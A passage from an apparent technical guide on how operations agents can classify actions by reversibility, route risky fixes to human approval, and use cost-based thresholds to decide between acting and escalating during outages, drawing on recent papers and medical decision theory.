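Whether an action can be undone depends on more than the command. At GitLab, the deletion that destroyed customers' data would have been harmless on the standby server. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives the example of an agent closing a browser tab that contains an unsaved draft. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. In all three browsers, it restored text that the page had saved after each edit, but not unsaved text in a rich editor.

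Preparation can make a destructive action reversible. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, every tool that changes something has one part that saves whatever an undo would need, one that makes the change, and one that reverses it. Before deleting a database, the tool saves a copy of its structure and contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards. Sending an email to an outsider and making a payment have no reverse step, so the system marks them as unrecoverable.

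Restoring a company's own records may not undo effects outside it. *L3M* (2026), which describes another system for running agents, puts actions in a separate tier if the system can restore the agent's own state but outsiders may already have seen the effect. For example, an agent can delete a false outage notice from a status page, but customers may already have read it.

### Five classes and a gate

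Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
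| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent can restore it without a person's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. The deletion at PocketOS was R3 at best, because only Railway could recover the data.

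A program assigns each action a class based on the tool and the request details, without using a language model. A gate then applies the company's policy. By default, it leaves R0 and R1 actions to the company's existing permissions and refers the rest to a person. It treats an unfamiliar tool as R4. A company can lower some actions to R1 by having the agent save the current state before acting, but if the save fails, the original class applies.

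Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a tool carry hints, such as whether it only reads data or might destroy some. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for 481 tools and compared the results with their own draft labels. The two differed for 118 tools. The hints cannot express R2, for instance. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent had to ask for approval. The hints would have let 20 of these run without the approval that the labels required, and would have required approval for 41 that the labels allowed to run without it.

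The draft labels may be wrong. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches, and only 75 ratings matched the labels. The reviewer kept one of the 31 tools labeled R1 in that class and moved the other 30 to a stricter one. Part of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see a change and who could carry out the recovery, and both depend on the company using the tool.

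The gate also didn't reduce interruptions. Over 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, such as customer service, it would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule requiring approval before every change. The burden could be even heavier for an operations agent, because R3 includes changes to a system's availability and, read literally, would require approval for every restart, drain and failover. A company can lower the class of such an action if it records a reason, and it would have to do so before an agent could restart anything without approval.

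### When undoing a change erases later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when someone else makes a change between the agent's action and the undo. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the file removed both edits every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to resolve.

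The same thing happened in Git, which programmers use to record versions of code. A colleague had added a version after the agent's, so the usual command for undoing the latest version removed the colleague's from the main record and left the agent's in place.

In a database test, the agent created a table, another program added a row to it, and the agent then deleted the table. The database now matched its original state, so a check comparing the two would have passed, even though the other program's row was gone. A safer, conditional undo restored an old value only if the current value was still the one the agent had written, and otherwise did nothing.

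These few hand-picked cases use small sets of test data, so they don't show how often undo fails. But later changes are likely during an outage, because engineers, automatic scaling programs and customers may all be changing the system at once.

An agent may not know whether there is anything to undo. Suppose it asks for two more servers and gets no reply. If it asks again, it may end up with four more. If it tries to undo a request that never took effect, it removes two servers that the shop needs. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from failed actions, finds that the remedy depends on when the failure occurs. If the failure comes before the change, the agent can safely try again. If the change succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the agent should check the system before trying again, or use a request number that lets the server ignore duplicates. A failure halfway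 through is the hardest to fix, because making each step safe to repeat doesn't repair a change that depends on several steps.

### Limiting the agent to seven actions

A company can give the agent a short list of permitted actions instead of sorting every possible command. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) allows seven actions. The agent proposes a plan made up of these actions, and a small trusted program checks it and carries it out.

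| Action | Declared type | How the program recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | Restartable | Restarts it again |
| Drain traffic from a service | Compensable | Restores the traffic |
| Restore traffic | Reversible | Drains it again |
| Cut off a failing dependency | Reversible | Resets the connection to its default |
| Limit the rate of requests | Reversible | Removes the limit |
| Add or remove capacity | Reversible | Makes the opposite change |
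| Roll back configuration | Compensable | Puts back the configuration it replaced |

The program blocks irreversible actions unless a person authorizes them separately. Failover is not on the list, but a company can add it by declaring its type, its undo step and the resources it affects.

These types describe how to recover if an action fails, whereas Waghmare and Sufi's classes are meant to show when an agent should ask. "Restartable" means the program can safely repeat the restart. Repeating it won't bring back orders that existed only in the service's memory, so the same restart could be R4. Bindschaedler points out that a reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it. In records from Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of 8 services and as many as 177. The program therefore requires the agent to drain traffic from heavily used services before restarting them.

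Bindschaedler counted an action as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. On a small live application, agents with unrestricted tools did harm in 90% of 30 incidents. Agents limited to the seven actions did none in 30 incidents, and none in another 50 when a second agent also reviewed the plans. Approved actions could still do harm in a harsher simulation, where the harm rate was 77% for unrestricted agents, 24% with the seven actions and 4% with the reviewer as well. The agents ran on GPT-4, and a current model with unrestricted tools might do less harm.

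The safer process was slower because the agents took about 13 seconds to diagnose, plan and review. Some services that would have recovered by themselves in about 10 seconds took 23 with the agents' help.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) applies a similar rule to security incidents. Its agent must write an undo script for every action it proposes, and a human must approve irreversible actions, such as wiping data or destroying a credential. The paper also counts disconnecting a machine as irreversible, although someone can reconnect it, so its categories partly reflect how serious an action is. It does not test whether the undo scripts work.

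### Undo steps for nine common fixes

The times below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared and practiced each undo step.

| Fix | Undo step | Undo time | Lasting loss | Worse than it looks if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | None; the program starts again | Seconds to minutes | Requests in progress and anything held only in memory | The program holds unsaved work, or many services depend on it |
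| Rollback | Reinstall the newer version | Minutes | Harm done while the old version ran | The data format has changed, or the rollback removes later fixes |
| Scale up | Remove the extra servers | Minutes | Rental cost | The new servers overload a shared database |
| Traffic drain | Send the traffic back | Seconds to minutes | Interrupted requests | The other servers lack spare capacity |
| Rate limit | Remove the limit | Seconds | Requests turned away | Rejected customers keep retrying |
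| Failover | Copy new data to the old primary, then switch back | Minutes to hours | Data that had not reached the standby | The standby is far behind, or both copies accept orders |
| Cache flush | Wait for the cache to refill | Minutes to hours | Slow or failed requests meanwhile | The database cannot carry the load without the cache |
| Credential rotation | Issue and distribute another credential | Minutes to hours | The old credential, if the agent destroyed it | A forgotten program still uses the old one |
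| Data deletion | Restore a backup | Hours, or never | Everything since the last backup | The backups are missing or stored with the data |

A cache stores recent results so the database doesn't have to compute them again. Rotating a credential means replacing a password or access key.

Failover becomes harder to reverse once the standby has accepted new orders. The old primary doesn't have those orders, and it may hold others that never reached the standby, so someone has to combine the two sets before switching back. That work helps explain why a mistaken failover costs $60,000 in the checkout outage and a mistaken configuration revert costs only $2,000.

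The speed of an undo can matter as much as its completeness. Suppose a mistaken drain adds $2,000 a minute to the shop's losses. The undo restores all of the traffic, but the mistake costs $2,000 if the undo takes one minute and $30,000 if it takes 15. Waghmare and Sufi set no time limit for R1, so a complete backup that takes 18 hours to copy back could qualify.

An agent can often choose a more reversible version of the same fix. For example, it can disable a credential first and destroy it a week later if nothing has broken.

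### How Stratus undoes a fix and tries again

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built undo into the agent itself. In Stratus, the agents that detect and diagnose a failure can only read from the system, one agent makes changes, and another undoes them. Each attempt at a fix works as follows:

1. Stratus records the state of the system.
2. It runs a plan of up to 20 commands and stores the earlier state of everything it changes. It refuses commands that it has no way to undo, or replaces them. Instead of deleting a file, for example, it moves the file to a backup disk.
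3. It measures how severe the failure is now.
4. If the failure is no worse than before, Stratus keeps the changes. If it is worse, Stratus undoes them in reverse order, starting with the latest.

Severity is a weighted sum:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy servers

In one of the paper's examples, a faulty program image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and undoing the change returns it to 15. To decide whether a failure is over, Stratus checks whether the alert has cleared, users' requests succeed and the system's components are healthy. If any check fails, it can try another plan, up to nine times.

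With GPT-4o, Stratus solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, an earlier benchmark, when it could undo failed repairs and retry. It solved 3 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 when it could try only once. Chen and colleagues suggest that a failed repair often leaves the system harder to fix. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but Clark and colleagues also credited undo-and-retry for Stratus's high repair rate in SREGym. However, retrying raised Stratus's average time per problem from 1.2 to 13.5 minutes. In the checkout outage, 13.5 minutes would cost $13,500.

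### What Stratus's guarantee assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that between attempts, the severity is never higher than when Stratus started. The proof is short. After each attempt, Stratus either keeps a state that is no worse or restores the previous one, so the severity can't rise from one attempt to the next. They call this property transactional no-regression, and it depends on three assumptions:

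- **Only one agent changes the system at a time.** Stratus uses a lock to enforce this among its own agents, but an on-call engineer may be changing the system too. An undo could then erase the engineer's fix, as the restored file erased the colleague's edit.
- **Undo restores the earlier state exactly.** Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this remains difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems.
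- **Each attempt is short.** The 20-command limit ensures this, although a single command can still do a great deal of damage.

Even if all three hold, customers can be worse off. The guarantee covers only the state after an attempt. In the paper's example of a drain, severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, and customers are affected by the temporary rise. The severity score also leaves out some kinds of harm. A fix that silently lost a day's orders but cleared the alerts would lower the score, and Stratus would keep it.

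Reports from real use suggest that exact undo is hard to achieve. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of recovery features used in coding agents and similar systems. Rollback or undo fully recovered the work in 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved point did so in 1 of 27. One user ran an undo command on an agent's bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes too. For another, the command reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helpers. People mostly report such features when they fail, so these counts greatly exaggerate the failure rate. But none of the 38 products covered could compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems, though several research systems attempt to do so.

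### Hidden irreversibility

A fix can look reversible because a command exists to reverse it, while the loss is in something that the command doesn't restore.

Rolling back software can cause failures that are hard to undo if the database's structure, or schema, has changed. Suppose a new release of a shop's software splits the address column into street and city and deletes the original. An hour later, the agent reinstalls the old software, which needs the deleted column, and every order fails. Someone must then recreate the column and fill it in for every customer, including those who ordered in the past hour. The shop can avoid this by keeping the old column up to date until nobody expects to return to the old software. Without that precaution, the agent should treat the rollback as hard to recover from.

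A restart can be irreversible if the program has unsaved work. If the checkout service has 400 paid orders in memory, averaging $50 each, a restart loses the records of $20,000 in orders, as much as waiting for the engineer would cost. The shop may be able to rebuild some of them from its payment provider's records. The agent should therefore check the queue for unsaved orders before restarting and, if possible, write them to disk.

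Draining servers at peak load can start a self-sustaining overload that may continue even after the traffic is sent back. Google's agents have to send drain requests through a separate control program. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that before a drain, the program checks that there is spare capacity and looks for other actions in progress. If it detects a higher risk than usual, it withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and requests an engineer's approval for the drain.

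Google's engineers have a name for the risk that a rollback also removes later fixes: the Intervening Pull Request Problem. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code. Suppose 5% of changes are fixes that the company can't safely do without. If a rollback removes *n* changes, the chance that it removes at least one of these fixes is:

1 − 0.95^*n*

This rises from 40% for 10 changes to 87% for 40. The increase matters because, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, engineering organizations aim to quadruple the number of changes they make with AI. Reinstalling a security patch takes minutes, but if an attacker copies customer records while the patch is missing, nothing can undo that.

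Besides switching off the faulty feature, Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose having an AI write a patch for the fault so that later changes stay in place, but they give no results for it. The agent would first have to find the faulty code, and the patch is new code that could be wrong. A simpler precaution is for the agent to list the changes a rollback would remove and check them for security patches.

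In the checkout outage, the agent should make similar checks before it relies on the estimate that a mistaken configuration revert would cost $2,000. It should save the current settings, find out whether anyone has changed them since the suspect change, and check that the old settings still work with the current data. It should also check whether the revert requires a database restart. If that restart would discard unsaved orders, a mistaken revert could cost far more than $2,000.

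## Calculating how sure the agent must be before it acts

The more harm a mistaken fix would do, the stronger the evidence an agent needs before applying it. Doctors have had a formula for this trade-off since 1975. With small changes, it gives an action threshold for each fix in an outage. When the probability that the diagnosis is correct is above that threshold, acting now has a lower expected loss than escalating.

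### The treatment threshold in medicine

Pauker and Kassirer's *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975) is about a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list that paper's assumptions in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*: the patient has one illness or none, an effective treatment exists, and both the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one are finite.

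Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, define the benefit *B* as how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it. The harm *H* is how much worse off a healthy patient is with it. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above:

1 / (1 + *B*/*H*)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. If doctors treated 100 patients who each had a 10% chance of being sick, ten would gain nine units of health each and 90 would lose one each, so the gains and losses would balance.

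Doctors' choices roughly follow this pattern. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) surveyed 41 people, nearly all practicing physicians. Fewer chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm. A model that also included intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better than the formula alone.

Besides treating a patient or doing nothing, a clinician can refer the patient to a higher level of care, which is close to what an agent does when it escalates. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies a threshold to this choice too.

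### The formula for an outage

If the agent does not act, an engineer will fix the outage later, so the benefit of acting is the loss avoided by not waiting. The formula needs three costs:

- *C* is the cost of a wrong action.
- *B* is the loss from delaying a right fix until the engineer applies it.
- *K* is the cost of calling the engineer, including working time and lost sleep.

If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*)*C*. Escalating always adds a loss of *K*, plus *B* if the agent's fix would have worked, so the expected loss from escalating is *K* + *pB*. If the diagnosis is false, the outage lasts until the engineer ends it either way, so the comparison can leave out that loss.

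Acting is cheaper when:

(1 − *p*)*C* < *K* + *pB*

*C* − *K* < *p*(*B* + *C*)

*p* > *p*\* = (*C* − *K*) / (*B* + *C*)

If *K* is zero, this is the medical formula with *C* in place of *H*. In the checkout outage, *B* is $20,000, and the agent's diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right. Taking *K* as zero gives these results:

| Fix | *C* | Threshold *p*\* | Average cost of acting | Average cost of escalating |
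|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revert the configuration | $2,000 | 0.09 | $800 | $12,000 |
| Fail over to the replica | $60,000 | 0.75 | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| Delete and rebuild | $2 million | 0.99 | $800,000 | $12,000 |

Only the revert passes. Four out of ten such reverts will fail, but as Gouvernet and colleagues point out, good decisions can have bad results. A company should therefore judge the agent over many outages.

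For a system that moderates online content, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates the cost of human review by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. Calculated the same way, *K* might be $150 for an hour of an engineer's time. That is small enough to ignore compared with $20,000, but in a minor incident it could determine whether the agent should act or call a human.

*C* has to include the cost of calling the engineer, because a failed fix usually ends with that call anyway. If *C* leaves it out, any *K* above $2,000 gives the revert a negative threshold, and the agent would try it with no evidence.

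### Why one threshold for every fix fails

A simpler rule, to act only when at least 90% sure, would block the revert in the checkout outage and cost the shop an extra $11,200. In another outage, where the agent was 95% sure, the rule would allow the rebuild, which costs $100,000 on average, compared with $19,000 for escalating.

No single confidence threshold works for both reverts and rebuilds. Any threshold above 0.09 blocks some worthwhile reverts, and any threshold below 0.99 permits some rebuilds that are worse than waiting. *Bayesian Decision Analysis*, an article on veterinary medicine, similarly says that a vet can choose a low-risk, low-cost treatment with little confidence in the diagnosis but needs much more certainty for a risky, expensive one.

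Even for a single fix, the right threshold changes with the length of the wait:

| Minutes until the engineer's fix | Revert | Failover | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.998 |

An agent that is 60% sure of the cause should fail over if the engineer is an hour away and it has no less disruptive fix, but not if the engineer is 20 minutes away. Because the threshold depends on how long the engineer will take to arrive, the agent should recalculate it as the outage continues.

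### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the agent reports 90% confidence in diagnoses that are right 60% of the time. Using the 90% figure, it calculates that a failover costs $6,000 on average and escalating costs $18,000, so it fails over and expects to save $12,000. At the actual 60% accuracy, a failover costs $24,000 on average and escalating costs $12,000, so failing over costs $12,000 more on average than escalating.

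Underconfidence can be just as expensive. If the agent reports 60% confidence but is right 90% of the time, it escalates at an average cost of $18,000 when a failover would have cost $6,000.

Whenever the agent picks the wrong side of the threshold, the extra cost is:

(*B* + *C*) × the distance between the true *p* and *p*\*

For the overconfident failover, this is $80,000 × 0.15, or $12,000. The same overconfidence does no harm for a revert, because both 60% and 90% are above the 9% threshold. Errors in confidence matter only when the threshold lies between the agent's stated confidence and the true probability.

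But when the stakes are high, a small error in the agent's confidence can be expensive. If an agent reports 99.5% confidence in a rebuild but is right 95% of the time, rebuilding costs the shop an average of $81,000 more than escalating.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove for a similar rule that a constant bias in either direction raises expected loss, and a larger bias raises it more. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a limit on the extra loss from miscalibration for an agent that hands difficult tasks to a stronger model. He concludes that better calibration helps more than a more sophisticated decision rule, and that the main danger is an agent that is confidently wrong.

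A company can partly correct for an agent's overconfidence if it knows where it occurs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) finds that separate thresholds for different classes of answer give better results than one general rule when probability estimates contain errors. For example, if the agent is overconfident only when it blames configuration changes, the company could require a higher stated confidence for those diagnoses.

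### Chow's rule for declining to answer

Computer scientists reached a similar formula from a different problem. A machine that reads handwritten digits can pass an unclear one to a person rather than guess. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when to do this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for declining to answer, the machine should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − *c*.

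*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection penalty of *c* = 0.2, where the machine answers if its probability of being correct is above 0.8. It answers whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An operations agent likewise only has to know whether *p*, the probability that its diagnosis is correct, is above the threshold for acting. If 30% and 80% are both above the threshold for reverting the configuration, the agent can revert it without knowing which value is right.

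Chow's rule gives the same thresholds as the outage formula if the team enters the full costs. Escalating costs $20,000 whatever caused the outage, and a mistaken failover costs $80,000 including the wait for the engineer, so the threshold is 1 − 20,000/80,000 = 0.75. If the team counts the wait in the cost of escalating but not in the cost of a mistaken failover, it compares $20,000 with $60,000 and gets 0.67, which is too low.

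*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost of declining that can vary from case to case. In the moderation system, a review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error. If reviewers catch every error, then under Chow's rule the system should accept any label with more than a 36% chance of being right.

### Whether language models weigh these costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking. Each model made a prediction, usually with a note on how accurate such predictions had been, then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate.

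The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, and the results varied widely. The estimate was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. For two other models, it was above 100%, which means they would probably escalate most decisions even if they were always right.

In one set of tests, the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, the same ratio as for the checkout failover. GPT-5-mini made the choice with the lower penalty 64.7% of the time by default, and 87.1% when the researchers told it the ratio and let it reason for longer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same changes raised the share from 62.0% to 78.8%.

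The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation, and its choices became almost perfect. But it needed to be told how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it made one up, usually 75–85%. Its arithmetic was still right, but it chose correctly in only 48–68% of cases at this cost ratio.

None of the eight models was a leading one in late 2026, and none of the tasks involved an outage. But a company does not need a model for this calculation. An ordinary program can look up the costs, compute the threshold and compare it with a diagnosis probability that the company has checked against past results.

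### When the engineer can be wrong too

The calculation so far assumes that the engineer is always right. Research on learning to defer studies systems that pass some decisions to an expert who also makes mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all errors cost the same and asking is free, the system should defer when its chance of being right is no higher than the expert's. An agent with a 60% chance of being right should therefore act if the engineer has only a 55% chance.

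Shaikh's formula also includes the cost of asking:

threshold = *q* − *γ*/*L*

Here *q* is the chance that the expert is right, *γ* is the penalty for escalating and *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. If the expert is right 95% of the time and the penalty for escalating is a tenth of the penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold is 0.85. Shaikh's expert is a stronger model, but the calculation is the same for a person.

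In both papers, whoever answers has the final word. During an outage, however, an engineer can still step in after the agent's fix has failed. Let *e* be the chance that the engineer first applies a wrong fix, and *D* the cost of doing so. If the agent's diagnosis is false, the engineer gets the problem either way, so this risk is the same for both options. If the diagnosis is true, acting avoids the risk. Escalating therefore costs *K* + *p*(*B* + *eD*), and the threshold becomes:

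*p*\* = (*C* − *K*) / (*B* + *eD* + *C*)

Suppose the engineer mistakenly makes a $60,000 failover in 10% of outages. Then *eD* is $6,000, and the agent's threshold for a failover falls from 0.75 to 0.70. The agent should fail over when it is only 60% sure if the engineer makes this mistake in at least a third of outages.

The formula assumes that the agent's failed fix doesn't make the engineer's work harder. If the fix destroys evidence or introduces a second fault, *C* has to include that harm. The company also needs an estimate of *e*. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns an expert's error rate from past cases and takes the expert's fee into account. Few companies are likely to have enough serious outages to do this for each engineer.

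### Fixes that fail or do harm when the diagnosis is right

In the outage example, the fix always works if the diagnosis is correct. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) extends the medical model to treatments that sometimes fail. If an outage fix works with probability *s* when the diagnosis is right, and a failed attempt does the same harm, *C*, whatever the reason, the agent should act only when *ps* is above *p*\*.

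With *s* at 80%, the threshold for *p* rises from 0.75 to 0.94 for the failover. For the rebuild it rises above 1, so the agent should escalate even if it is certain of the cause.

A fix can also do harm when the diagnosis is right. Pauker and Kassirer assume that a sick patient suffers the treatment's side effects too, so *B* must be the benefit minus the harm from those side effects. If the configuration revert requires a restart that loses $20,000 of unsaved orders, which an engineer would have saved first, a correct revert gains the shop nothing, so *B* is zero and the threshold rises to 1.

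### When the costs are guesses

The $60,000 cost of a mistaken failover is an estimate. If the true cost is between $30,000 and $120,000, the threshold is between 0.60 and 0.86. An agent that is 95% sure is above that whole range and can act, but if it is 70% sure, the right decision depends on the true cost.

Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, argue that the need to put a number on every cost is the main reason doctors rarely use the 1975 formula. They turn the question around. Given the probability of disease, how many times worse would it have to be to leave a sick patient untreated than to treat a healthy one? The answer is:

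*r*\* = (1 − *p*) / *p*

In their example, a urine test finds bacteria in a healthy 40-year-old woman who has no symptoms of an infection. The chance that she will develop symptoms is about 6%, so *r*\* is about 16. Nixon and colleagues can't calculate the harm from either mistake, but they doubt that failing to treat her would be 16 times as bad as giving her needless antibiotics, so they recommend waiting.

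For an outage, the same step gives the highest cost of a wrong action that the agent should risk:

*C* < (*K* + *pB*) / (1 − *p*)

At 60% confidence, this limit is $30,000. The engineers who set up the agent only have to agree that a mistaken revert would cost less than that on average, which is much easier than agreeing that it costs $2,000.

### Rising losses and rare disasters

If the shop's loss rate doubles from $1,000 to $2,000 a minute after ten minutes because customers start to leave for good, *B* is $30,000 and the failover's threshold falls to 0.67. But a higher loss rate doesn't always lower the threshold, because it also makes time wasted on a wrong fix more expensive. If a mistaken revert does no harm beyond wasting two minutes, doubling the loss rate throughout the outage doubles both *B* and *C*, and the threshold stays at 0.09.

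Rare disasters are harder to deal with because *C* is an average. Suppose 98 out of 100 mistaken failovers cost $20,000 each, and the other two lose so many orders that they cost $2 million each. The average is about $60,000. A company that has recorded 20 mistaken failovers has a 67% chance of having seen only $20,000 ones. It would set *C* at $20,000, calculate a threshold of 0.50 and allow the failover at 60% confidence. To avoid this, it should include a plausible disaster in the average even if it has never had one.

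An average may also understate how much a disaster matters. If a $2 million loss would bankrupt the shop, it is worse than a hundred losses of $20,000 spread over several years. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues let a patient give the harms of treatment more weight than the benefits. If the shop triples the weight it gives to the cost of a mistaken failover, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.90. This weight is a business decision, so the company's managers should choose it before an outage.

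### Choosing between several fixes

A fix that passes its threshold is better than escalating, but another fix may be better still. At 80% confidence, a failover costs $12,000 on average and escalating costs $16,000, so the failover passes. The revert deals with the same cause and costs $400 on average, so the agent should choose it.

When fixes address different causes, the agent can compare how much each would save relative to escalating:

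saving = *K* + *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the checkout failed because of a memory fault. Restarting the payment program would fix that fault, but would cost $3,000 if the fault is elsewhere. On average, the revert saves $11,200 and the restart saves $3,900. Both actions are justified, but the agent should try the revert first because it saves more.

A failed revert changes the probabilities. In the worked outage, it rules out the configuration as the cause, so the probability of the memory fault rises from 30% to 75% (30 of the remaining 40 percentage points). The agent should recalculate before each attempt, using the time left until the engineer arrives. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* examines the similar problem of a doctor choosing between several treatments.

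Running another check may also be an option. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), also by Pauker and Kassirer, adds a middle range of probabilities in which the doctor should test before deciding.

### Whether to ban some actions

A company can also forbid an agent to take certain actions alone, however confident the agent is. For the rebuild, such a ban costs very little, because even an agent that is right 99.5% of the time would save the shop only about $9,900 per outage on average by acting. A single mistake costs $2 million. Before trusting the agent to act, the shop would have to know the agent's accuracy to within about half a percentage point. Few teams have even the 300 or so consecutive correct diagnoses needed to show that accuracy is above 99%.

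A ban also protects against mistakes that *p* doesn't cover, such as running a deletion on the wrong machine, as happened at GitLab. A company can enforce a ban by withholding permissions, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent's confidence or on anyone's estimate of the possible harm.

The main argument against bans is that the same command can be disastrous in one place and harmless in another. A ban on all deletions would stop an agent from clearing old temporary files off a full disk, so the shop would have to wait 20 minutes for an engineer to do it.

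Waiting can also cost more than the worst mistake. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, so a 20-minute wait would have cost around $200 million. If shutting down the order router by mistake had cost $2 million, an agent would have needed to be only about 1% sure of its diagnosis before doing it. A ban on agents shutting down live trading systems would have prevented the one action that could have limited the loss. Such a ban also depends on somebody being able to answer the agent's call, which was in doubt at Rogers.

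The formula suggests banning the agent from any action whose threshold is higher than the accuracy its record can support. For example, a record of 54 correct diagnoses out of 60 supports an accuracy of 80–95%. That is enough for a failover, which has a threshold of 75%, but not for a rebuild, which has a threshold of 99%. The best single estimate is 90%, so using the lower end of the range is cautious, but it allows for future outages that differ from past ones.

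The company should define the ban by what an action would destroy, because a command's name doesn't reliably indicate that. It could let the agent delete a server's data once a separate program has confirmed that the server is an unused standby and that a tested backup exists. A person would have to approve every other deletion.

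## Deciding whether another check is worth the delay

An agent that is 60% sure of its diagnosis can run another check before it decides. The value of information is how much that check is expected to reduce the loss from the agent's decision. The check is worth running if this value is greater than the loss caused by the delay.

*Value of Information* (2026) applies the idea to agents that can ask their users questions and credits it to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). It criticizes methods that only try to reduce uncertainty for ignoring what is at stake in the decision.

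### A three-minute check before a failover

In the checkout outage, suppose the agent can replay some failed payments on a test database that has the old settings. This takes three minutes, which costs $3,000. The check is 90% accurate either way: it confirms a true diagnosis 90% of the time and rejects a false one 90% of the time. In 100 such outages, the results would be:

| | Check confirms | Check rejects | Total |
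|---|---|---|---|
| The configuration change is the cause | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Something else is the cause | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Bayes' rule gives the new diagnosis probability by looking only at the column for the result that came back:

- After a confirmation, *p* is 54/58, or 93%. That is above the failover's action threshold of 75%, so the agent fails over.
- After a rejection, *p* is 6/42, or 14%, so the agent calls the engineer.

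The agent still makes ten mistakes: four wrong failovers at $60,000 each and six unnecessary waits for the engineer at $20,000 each. These mistakes cost an average of $3,600 per outage, and the check adds $3,000, for a total of $6,600. Without the check, the agent's best choice is to call the engineer, at an average cost of $12,000. The information is therefore worth $8,400 before subtracting the cost of the check, which would pay for itself even if it took eight minutes.

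### Results that cannot change the decision

The check is not worth making before a configuration revert. Reverting at once costs $800 on average, so even a perfect check could save no more than $800, the cost of a 48-second delay. This check would not help even if it caused no delay, because *p* after a rejection is 14%, still above the revert's 9% threshold, so the agent would revert anyway. With the delay, the average cost rises to $3,800.

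The check doesn't help with the rebuild either. Even a confirmation would raise *p* only to 93%, below the rebuild's 99% threshold, so the agent would call the engineer whatever the result.

Tewari (2026) proves in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* that when an agent's plan has broken, measuring the damage has value only if the agent thinks the damage could lie on either side of the point where the best response changes. Similarly, in *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (2026), a diagnostic report is worthless if one recovery plan is best for almost every possible report. Before starting a check, an agent should therefore work out what it would do after each possible result, and skip the check if the answer is always the same.

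### The two testing thresholds

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer give two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can run a test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the testing threshold and treat without a test above the test-treatment threshold. Between the two, the doctor should run the test and follow the result.

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas that include the cost of the test. For an outage, let *T* be the cost of the check, *Se* the chance that it confirms a true diagnosis, and *Sp* the chance that it rejects a false one. *B* is still the loss from delaying a right fix, and *C* the cost of a wrong action. If calling the engineer is free, checking and then following the result costs:

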